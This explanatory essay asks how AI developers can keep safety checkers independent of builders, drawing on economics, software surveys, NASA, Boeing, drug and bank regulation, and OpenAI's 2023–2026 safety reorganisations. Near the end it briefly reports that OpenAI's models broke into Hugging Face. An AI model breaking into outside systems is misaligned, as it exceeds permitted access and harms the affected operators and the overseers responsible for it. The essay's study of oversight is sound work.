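- Hirao (1993), in *Task Assignment and Agency Structures*, looks at workers who first evaluate a project and then run it, which is nearer to checking and building. One worker should do both if the employer can observe neither kind of effort and both are costly compared with the project's profit. Hirao also describes a case for two, when the effort of running the project is unobservable.

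The models also disagree about whether high stakes favor separate workers, and high stakes matter a great deal for AI. *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions* (Schmitz, 2005) considers research followed by product development, where success in the first makes effort in the second more effective. If the product is valuable enough, the employer wants full effort on development whatever happened in research, and separate workers cost less. If it is worth less, the employer wants that effort only after successful research. One bonus can then motivate a single worker through both stages, which saves the employer all of a separate researcher's pay. In *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2016), however, a single worker is usually best, and separate workers are better only when the tasks complement each other and success is worth little.

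A more basic problem is that the employer in Schmitz's models can verify whether each task succeeded. A company that lets Dana check her own AI model may have only her word that the check went well. We can therefore learn little from Schmitz's models about self-review, which is the main reason for separating the roles.

In *Public-private partnerships versus traditional procurement*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2012) model a firm that builds and runs a facility. The firm can investigate future costs early and use what it learns to bargain for more money. The government still prefers a combined firm when it can't measure the builder's effort well, because the prospect of that later profit encourages the firm to innovate. When it can measure effort well, it prefers separate firms. AI developers can't measure a builder's care very well, which favours combining the jobs, but the builder would then know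 more about the risks than anyone else and could withhold that knowledge. Giving the employer better access to the builder's information may not solve this problem, since Schmitz finds in a later model that such access can either strengthen or weaken the case for a combined firm.

Finding faults can also prevent the launch that the builder is working towards. Kusterer reports an experiment with 474 participants on tasks that conflict directly like this. Some participants played merchants and others played sales representatives, who could pay to promote a product. When one representative handled two products and promoting either hurt sales of the other, representatives promoted both significantly less often than in the other set-ups. But merchants earned slightly more on average with one representative than with two, contrary to the theory, partly because some representatives repaid generous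 wages by promoting both products anyway. A builder who feels well treated might likewise look for faults that she has an incentive to ignore, though a few euros in a laboratory are a much smaller temptation than a launch bonus.

### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies have tried both arrangements for years. The research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who write and run software and published the results in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). It sorted them into four groups, from "low" to "elite" performers, by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused failures, and how quickly they restored service afterwards. The typical respondent in the low group said 46–60% of changes caused failures, compared with 0–15% in the other three groups.

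Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its explanation is that approvals slow releases, so teams release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to cause problems. The survey data supported this explanation.

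This is evidence that outside approval is slow, but weaker evidence that approval causes failures. Two of the four measures that define a low performer track speed, so any process that delays releases pushes an organisation towards the low group even if it prevents some failures. Cause and effect may also run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which would leave the least reliable organisations with the most approvals even if the approvals helped.

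DORA collected the survey answers at a single point in time, so they can't be used to separate these explanations. Respondents reported their own failure rates. DORA recruited them through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, which probably left out organisations unfamiliar with its methods. The estimated link between approvals and performance was also statistically weaker than most others in the study.

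The earlier results aren't entirely clear either. The 2019 report says previous research found formal approval "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which literally means that approval went with fewer failures. But the book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports no correlation with failures and calls outside approval worse than no approval process.

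DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and proposes that a colleague on the same team review each one. Its results therefore bear on whether the reviewer should be a teammate or an outsider. A teammate knows the code and can look at it the same day, while DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people on a distant board may not understand what a change will do. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) found a similar pattern with outside suppliers. Low-performing teams were almost four times as likely as the highest performers to outsource whole functions such as testing.

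A slow check is worth more where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. The failures in these surveys, such as outages, are mostly ones that users notice quickly and engineers can reverse. Some AI model failures are similar, but if a model helps a customer plan an attack, the company may not find out for months, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Who wrote Windows Vista

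Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used company records instead of a survey to study more than 3,000 compiled program files from Microsoft's Windows Vista, built from over 50 million lines of code. Their measures for each file included how many engineers had edited its code, how many of those engineers had since left the company, and how widely the editors were spread across Microsoft's management structure.

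They then used these measures of who had worked on a file, and those people's position in the company, to predict which files would be failure-prone after release. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and tested it on the rest. About 86% of the files the model flagged were failure-prone, and it caught 84% of all failure-prone files. Models based on properties of the code did worse. The equivalent figures were 79% and 80% for a model based on how much the code had changed, and 79% and 66% for one based on the code's complexity.

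The result fits the idea that knowledge gets lost when work passes between distant teams, but a good predictor of failures doesn't necessarily cause them. An important or difficult part of Windows would attract engineers from many teams and might also fail more often, however Microsoft organised the work. The study also covers only one product at one company, and it measured who edited the code, not who reviewed it. It gives an AI developer a reason to build a safeguard within one team, but provides little evidence about whether an outsider should test the safeguard afterwards.

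### Embedded engineers with a separate final checker

A developer may be able to put safety engineers in its product teams and also keep a separate checker for the launch decision. The embedded engineer attends design meetings, knows why the medical texts went back into the training data, and can ask for a fix while it is still easy to make. The final checker reports to a different manager and judges whether the evidence is good enough.

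*Optimal Task Design* (Khalil, Kim and Shin, 2006) offers some theoretical support for a mixture. It considers a worker who plans a project when the employer can't observe what the planning produced. In their model, letting the same worker carry out the project encourages careful planning, but partial integration encourages it most, because the threat of handing the project to a second worker can make the planner easier to motivate. In software, DORA recommends that teammates review ordinary changes and that teams flag high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. A central board can then concentrate on large decisions, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier release.

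The arrangement needs more people. If a developer has five product teams and three central checkers, adding an embedded engineer to each team raises the safety staff from three to eight. At a five-person start-up, one embedded engineer and one final checker would be two-fifths of the company.

Separation also takes time, although the developer has some choice about when to spend it. Suppose a final checker who knows nothing about a model delays the launch by ten working days while she assesses it. If she instead spends one day a week following the twelve-week project, she might need only four days at the end. The launch comes six days sooner, but she works 16 days instead of ten. After three months with the builders, she may also be more reluctant to disappoint them.

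Two sets of checkers may not provide two independent checks. If the final checker reads only the embedded engineer's test results, both reviews will miss whatever those tests missed, so she needs time to run some tests of her own, including on any safeguards that the embedded engineer designed. The builders could also become even less careful because two other people are looking for faults. And a final checker who gains nothing from a launch may still block models that the company ought to release, like the checker in the launch example.

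A developer can reduce the extra work by sending only high-risk changes to the final checker, as DORA's advice suggests. A new colour scheme for a chatbot doesn't need a second safety review, but a new ability to run code on customers' computers probably does. If builders sort the changes, though, they can avoid the final check by calling a risky change routine. The checker could write the sorting rules before the project starts and review a sample of the changes builders marked as routine.

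## How other industries keep checkers independent

A checker outside the product team can still depend on it for money, data or her job. Aerospace, medicine, banking and car-making have dealt with this problem for decades, often after disasters. Their rules and failures suggest dividing independence into six parts.

| Component | What the checker needs | How a company can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
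| Reporting line | A manager who isn't responsible for the product | The head of product writes her appraisal |
| Budget | Money, staff and equipment that the builders don't control | The product team buys only as much checking as it wants |
| Stop authority | The power to delay or block a launch | Executives treat her refusal as advice |
| Access to information | The builders' data and records, and the means to run her own tests | She sees only a summary that the builders wrote |
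| Protection from dismissal | Security against losing her job, pay or prospects over a finding | Her name comes up first when the company makes cuts |
| Route of appeal | A way to take a disagreement to someone above both sides | Complaints go through the manager they concern |

A company can't easily make up for a missing component of independence by strengthening another. If Ravi can block any launch but sees only Dana's summary of her tests, he will block only the models she describes as dangerous. If he sees everything but could lose his job for objecting, he may find a fault and keep quiet. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but the plants still chose and paid them. At an AI developer, a checker's budget also includes computing power. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its supply.

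### Safety staff on programme money

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

After the loss of Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office that was independent of its programmes and led by someone who reported directly to NASA's head. NASA set up the office within months, but safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA still hadn't introduced when Columbia was lost.

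In practice, the shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres and decided for itself how much it needed, so the people checking the programme relied on it for their livelihoods. The safety staff also couldn't afford detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either accept the engineers' conclusions or argue with people who nearly always had more information. The Board thought that under these conditions, pressure over cost and schedule could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally".

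One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so NASA was in effect asking him to assess his own work independently.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that might have proved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, because somebody should have to show that a risky operation is safe. Other engineers described their worries in emails to colleagues, but the emails never reached the managers running the mission. The safety staff in the relevant meetings were largely silent.

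Better-funded safety staff might not have spoken up. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and people throughout the programme saw it as a maintenance problem. Staff in an independent office might have thought the same if they had spent their careers at NASA.

The Board compared NASA with three organisations that had better records. Two were US Navy programmes. One keeps submarines watertight, and the other, Naval Reactors, is responsible for their nuclear power plants. In both, the people responsible for cost and schedule can't relax a technical safety requirement on their own, because someone else is in charge of the requirements. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years. The Board valued this because it preserves knowledge, but a long term also makes it harder to remove a director over one unwelcome decision.

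At Naval Reactors, engineers are responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office, and the important boundary is between those engineers and the managers responsible for budget and schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticized NASA for keeping its system safety engineers too separate from mainstream engineering to influence designs. An AI developer copying this approach would focus less on separating safety researchers from other engineers and more on separating both groups from the people who commit to launch dates.

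The third organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, checks rockets for the US Air Force. It follows each one from design to launch, then sends the Air Force a letter verifying that the rocket is ready. The Board credited this work with helping to keep the failure rate at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. However, the figures came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and the two groups of launches probably differed in other ways, such as how much customers would spend to avoid a failure.

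### NASA's technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority, not the shuttle programme, would be able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement. One board member, quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The programme tracked 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. About three-quarters of them had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

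NASA began by giving individual experts formal warrants to make technical decisions on any programme. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that 44 experts held warrants, and that even the least influential employee needed at most two complaints to reach Rex Geveden, the official who had delegated the authority.

NASA has since changed the details but kept the principle. According to its *Office of Chief Engineer*, the authority starts with the head of the agency and passes through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer to selected people at each centre. These people approve waivers of the requirements they are responsible for. Programme managers remain responsible for flying safely.

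NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes how the agency handles the other components for engineers who hold this authority on a project. They belong to the centre's engineering organisation, whose managers sign their appraisals, and their funding doesn't come from the project. They also sit on the project's review boards, where they get information an outsider might not. The *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) records senior managers' decision to keep the separate funding.

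When people with technical authority also have programme duties, NASA's *Technical Authority Process* limits their power to decide on waivers, on the principle that nobody can grade their own work. A small AI developer could similarly let its chief engineer hold both roles but have somebody else decide on exceptions to the safety policy.

A NASA employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can also appeal. Under the procedure in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, they can ask for the disagreement to be recorded and for higher management to review and decide it. Employees with concerns like those emailed in 2003 therefore have somewhere to send them, as long as they are willing to give their names.

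In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March. In February 2026, NASA released an investigation based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes shouting in meetings, and optimistic presentations that some interviewees took for lobbying. One interviewee compared arguing the opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof 23 years earlier.

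The investigators also found that NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme left it without enough knowledge of the capsule to certify it confidently. NASA had formal authority as the checker, but it had let the builder keep the information it needed. It also had a stake in the outcome because it wanted two companies that could carry crews. Aerospace America reports that this aim at times overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems. Still, NASA didn't put the astronauts back in the capsule. Its checks may have helped with that decision, but the investigation gives little reason to think they had removed the pressure.

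NASA also has outside advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. The panel has no power to stop a flight, but it keeps raising objections. In October 2026, it was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for a Moon landing, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026). Other advisers have had less security. Protecting individual advisers from dismissal does little if someone can abolish the whole committee, and by July 2026 the Trump administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026).

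### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees know the aircraft better than a government inspector could, and the FAA doesn't have enough staff to replace them. When an employee checks a design, she acts on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer still pays her and makes decisions about her career.

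Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) investigated and, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cited Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of the respondents, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

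The survey measured employees' perceptions more than a year before the first crash. It can't show that pressure led anyone to approve the faulty software, or that 39% of the employees had approved something unsafe. The 29% figure may be more troubling, because it concerns protection from dismissal and the route of appeal. A company whose checkers are afraid to report pressure will also tend to underestimate it.

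The committee also found a problem with how information reached the FAA. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing classed as catastrophic. Several of the employees to whom the FAA had delegated its checking knew about the result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency, and no rule specifically required them to.

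In 2020, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine the arrangement. The panel published its review in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had by then changed who these employees reported to, and the panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. At an AI developer, Ravi could be in the same position if he reported to a new head of safety but the head of product still had a vote on his bonus.

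The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's authority. In July 2026, it said the company could again certify all of its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). It covers certificates for individual aircraft leaving the factory, not design approvals. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that in November, the transport department's inspector general began an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

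### The power to reject a batch of medicine

Drug factories give their internal checkers much more authority to block a product. A US regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit that can approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Finished drugs stay in quarantine until the unit releases them.

Requiring approval works differently from granting a veto. If Ravi can only veto a launch, it goes ahead unless he acts, so a manager can get it through by rushing him or keeping him busy. If the launch needs his approval, a delay keeps the product off the market, so the product team has a reason to bring him what he needs. The burden of proof then falls on the product team, whereas in the Columbia case it fell on the engineers who raised concerns.

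The regulation also lets the unit review production records to make sure that staff have fully investigated any errors, and it requires the company to give the unit adequate laboratory facilities. The unit also approves or rejects the specifications that affect a drug's quality. Otherwise, a production manager could avoid a rejection by loosening the specification, without having to overrule the unit.

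A checker who gains nothing from a launch might reject far too much. Written specifications reduce this problem because the unit judges whether a batch meets standards the company set in advance, and doesn't have to weigh the patient's needs against the firm's profits each time. A manager who suspects the unit of being overcautious can point to the test results.

The regulation requires the unit to have authority but leaves the company to ensure that authority in practice. It doesn't specify who manages the head of the unit, who sets her pay, or how she could appeal if an executive overruled her. European manufacturing rules go further by requiring the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other.

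Small firms can comply without fully separating these roles. In *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that one person could handle both production and quality in very limited circumstances. It recommended that another qualified person, who wasn't involved in production, periodically review the quality work. A start-up where one person both trains and tests the models could similarly have an engineer from elsewhere review the test records every few months.

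### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on the risks of these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

According to the guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from the model's developers and when their pay encourages the work. Competence means knowing enough to criticise a model properly. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. Competence isn't one of the six components of independence, but it is a useful addition because even a fully independent checker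 can't do much without understanding the model.

SR 11-7 treated independence as a means to an end. It said that separate reporting lines could help, but that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes. It allowed developers to do some of the validation, provided that an independent person critically reviewed their work. A bank could therefore use the developers' knowledge of a model without relying on them to judge it. One sign that the review is working would be a record of models that changed because of it. Separate reporting lines would offer little reassurance if a bank's reviewers had examined 60 models and none had changed as a result.

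On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves banks to sort out many AI concerns for themselves. The OCC says regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. For now, an AI developer can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but can't cite SR 11-7 as a current requirement.

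Some evidence suggests that powerful checkers help banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied 74 large US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score rose if the company had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and among its five highest-paid, and if that officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also depended on how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

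Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower "tail risk", measured by the average return on a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

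The study wasn't an experiment, so cautious banks may have appointed stronger risk officers, in which case the banks' existing caution would explain the result. The researchers tried to account for this statistically, but a bank's appetite for risk is hard to measure and can change along with its management. They also used pay as a sign of influence. High pay may show that colleagues have to take a risk officer seriously, but if most of it depends on the share price, it creates the conflict of interest that a flat salary avoids.

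### Graded independence in cars

Separate checkers are expensive, and car makers have a standard method for deciding when they are worth the money. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, sets four levels of independence for the people who check safety work.

| Level | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but if the company does it, a different person from the author must carry it out |
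| I1 | A different person must do it |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, with a different direct manager, must do it |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation must do it, independent in management, resources and authority over release |

Of the six components, I2 adds a separate reporting line, at least at the first level of management. I3 adds separate resources and keeps the author's department from controlling the checker's decision on release. The levels don't directly cover protection from dismissal or a route of appeal.

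The level of independence a company needs depends on the danger. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. These ratings give a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding. A fault that could disable the steering at motorway speed would usually get a much higher grade than one affecting a rear light. Some hazards fall below the scale and need only ordinary quality management. The overall safety assessment has no independence requirement at grade A, but needs I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D.

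A car's builders could avoid the stricter checks by giving a hazard a low grade, much as an AI developer could by calling a risky change routine. ISO 26262 guards against this by requiring I3, its highest level of independence, for the review of the hazard analysis, whatever the grade.

### Limits of the comparison

Checkers in these industries can often use agreed tests. If a specification requires every tablet to contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose, one laboratory can measure the tablets and a second can repeat the measurement. A result of 70% is clearly a failure. AI developers have some tests like this, such as measuring how often a filter blocks a fixed list of requests for help with weapons. But no agreed test shows that a model won't deceive its users or that nobody will find a way around the filter.

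Many of these industries also know roughly how often things fail. ISO 26262 suggests that dangerous random hardware failures in a grade D system should happen less than once in 100 million hours of operation, and engineers can estimate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. By 2003, the US nuclear navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. If we assume that every reactor-year carries the same risk, that record rules out an accident rate above about one per 1,800 reactor-years, with 95% confidence.

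If an AI developer has released 12 models without a disaster, the same calculation shows that the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 22% per release. Even this figure is too favourable, because the next model will probably be more capable than the previous 12 and people will use it in new ways. In this respect, the shuttle is a closer comparison than the submarine. NASA had few flights to learn from, and mistook the ones that survived foam strikes for evidence that foam was harmless.

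The authority to stop a release is harder to use without agreed tests. A quality unit can reject a tablet because it measured too weak, but a safety team may have only its own judgement to justify rejecting a model. The chief executive can overrule that judgement by finding an expert who disagrees. The burden of proof therefore matters more for AI than for medicines, because often neither side can prove its case, and whichever side has to will lose. Requiring proof that every model is safe might mean releasing nothing, so a developer would need to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

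In medicine and aviation, a regulator with legal powers also backs the company's own checkers. A quality manager under pressure to release a batch can tell her boss that doing so would be illegal. Rules for AI are newer and seldom specify what result a model must achieve.

The structures may not suit a research organisation either. A commentary in SpaceNews argues that NASA "is not the nuclear Navy" and that refocusing the agency solely on safety and related technical expertise would have damaged the research that made it valuable. Naval Reactors can keep the same requirements for decades because its reactors change slowly. An AI developer that kept the same requirements for even two years would probably end up testing for the wrong dangers.

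Some of the components depend less on a mature science than others. A developer can fund its checkers separately, keep the head of product out of their appraisals and let them appeal to the board even without an agreed test for deception. The authority to reject a model is easiest to transfer where results can be measured, as with the weapons filter. For questions such as deception, the banks' approach fits better, in which checkers can see the builders' evidence, run their own tests and get the model changed. But a bank can eventually compare a model's predictions with the loans that went bad, while an AI developer may get no such feedback until something has gone seriously wrong.

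## How AI developers have split and merged their safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2023, much of it publicly. These changes show how quickly a company can remove a checker's budget, manager or team, but it is harder to tell how much the checking itself changed.

### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

In 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find safe ways of building AI more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, Fortune reported that the team never got the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had promised.

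A promised share of the machines is of little use to a team if somebody else schedules them. Suppose Ravi's team is due 20 of a company's 100 machines, but the people training the next model allocate them each month. His team might get all 20 for eleven months and only five in the month before a launch, when it needs them most. Its average for the year would still be almost 19, so the company could say it had nearly kept its promise.

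OpenAI absorbed its AGI Readiness team into other departments in October 2024. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Achiam announced in July that he was leaving.

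OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both ended when their leaders left. The company may have closed them because nobody senior remained to run them, or because of the same disagreements that drove the leaders out. Either way, the teams seem to have depended heavily on the standing of a few people. A checker whose team depends on her standing would do well to get its budget and reporting line into the company's written rules while she still has influence with the chief executive.

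### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who also led its work on alignment (making models behave as people intend). She became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, and replaced Johannes Heidecke, who left.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, had seen. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

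Shorter release cycles worsen the problems that Chen attributes to late checks. A ten-day review takes up a ninth of a 90-day cycle but a third of a 30-day one, so a company with a shorter cycle will want to shorten the review or start it sooner. Safety staff who already work with the researchers can start sooner.

TNW reports that critics of the merger argue a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The merger lowers the point at which the two teams' reporting lines meet. If the research and safety managers disagree and report to different executives, those executives must reach an agreement or take the dispute to the chief executive. If both managers report to the same executive, she can settle it herself. That saves time on trivial disputes, but the chief executive may never learn about the serious ones.

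If safety testers and researchers have different direct managers but answer to the same vice president, the testers could still meet level I2 on the car industry's scale of independence, though level I3 would be hard to claim.

By TNW's count, the July merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) had already described reorganising the company's research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together.

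### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team looked for catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for biology, hacking and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, now described as head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added the denial to its original story and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version and said it understood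 that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

In both accounts, different people are in charge of different subjects. The accounts differ mainly on whether those people still form a team, which affects their independence. A biology lead who works in a product team and reports to its manager depends on someone who wants the product to ship. If she reports to Jain, her immediate manager is responsible for safety, although Jain reports to the executive who also runs research.

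In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. The preparedness team's leadership had also changed often. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, an early head of the team, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 to work on healthcare. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

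Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, defended the restructuring. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that advances in the technology called for "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". According to TNW, this might help because a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and its members may write assessments of models they know less well than the engineers do.

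Critics worry that no single team now sees all the risks. Suppose a company will accept a 2% chance of a disaster from a launch. Its leads for hacking, biology and self-improvement each find a 1% chance in their own subject and consider that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the total is almost 3%, and the company should hold the launch. Somebody needs to add up the estimates to notice this, even if every lead has done their job correctly. Risks can also combine, for instance if a model's hacking skills give it access to biological data that it couldn't otherwise get.

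At OpenAI, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do the adding up, since the leads report to her and the group reviews test results across subjects. This makes the worry less serious, as long as one of them looks at the total instead of only checking each subject against its own limit. A separate Preparedness team might not have looked at the total either.

### Comparing the work before and after

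Outsiders can follow a company's team names more easily than they can count the tests its staff ran or the faults they fixed. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports figures and a list of teams from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. He gave them during the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The teams covered guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. Kolter also said that other teams were continuing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research. He helps to oversee the company he was describing, and "some" could mean most of the research or very little.

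In April 2025, the Financial Times did report on the work itself, writing that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions weren't very fair. If the report was right, testers were already under high pressure more than a year before the merger, so returning to the earlier structure wouldn't necessarily relieve it.

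The August slowdown is the best evidence in favour of the new structure, because it shows that a company can stop training even when its safety staff report through a research executive. The slowdown came after the merger, and OpenAI accepted considerable cost and delay to its research. It held back training runs and paused much of its other work on Astra until it could move that work into more secure computing environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

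However, OpenAI had just learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a developer with any safety structure might have ordered a pause after that. TNW observed that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision. It could have been safety staff, security engineers, or executives worried about another break-in.

Comparing launches doesn't help much in judging the merger's effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of the merger and Astra about two months later. Astra went through stricter controls, but it was also better at hacking and came after the break-in. To isolate the merger's effect, OpenAI would have had to launch the same model under each structure.

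### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI's formal approval chain changed less than its teams did. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a worrying test result can pass through four groups before a launch.

| Group | What it does | What it can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Test the model and its safeguards | Report the result |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the reports | Ask for more tests or recommend against launch |
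| Management | Makes the launch decision | Refuse or delay the launch |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees launches with the full board | Delay the launch |

OpenAI usually starts testing with automated evaluations, for which it sets warning scores in advance. It tries to test a model version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. If no result reaches its warning score, the advisory group may conclude that no further action is needed. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The people who choose the tests and set the warning scores therefore strongly influence what the group investigates.

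Under the framework, the advisory group must also try to make its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. This should discourage it from blocking a whole product over a fault in one feature. But when the evidence is weak and gathering more would require a long delay, a cautious member may feel that recommending the delay is asking for too much.

Each group also tends to know less than the one before it. The testers can examine the model's individual answers, the advisory group reads reports, and management gets a recommendation and then briefs the board committee. If each handover passes on 90% of the serious concerns, about 73% reach the committee after three handovers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would also regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Those meetings are more useful if the staff can speak without their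 managers in the room.

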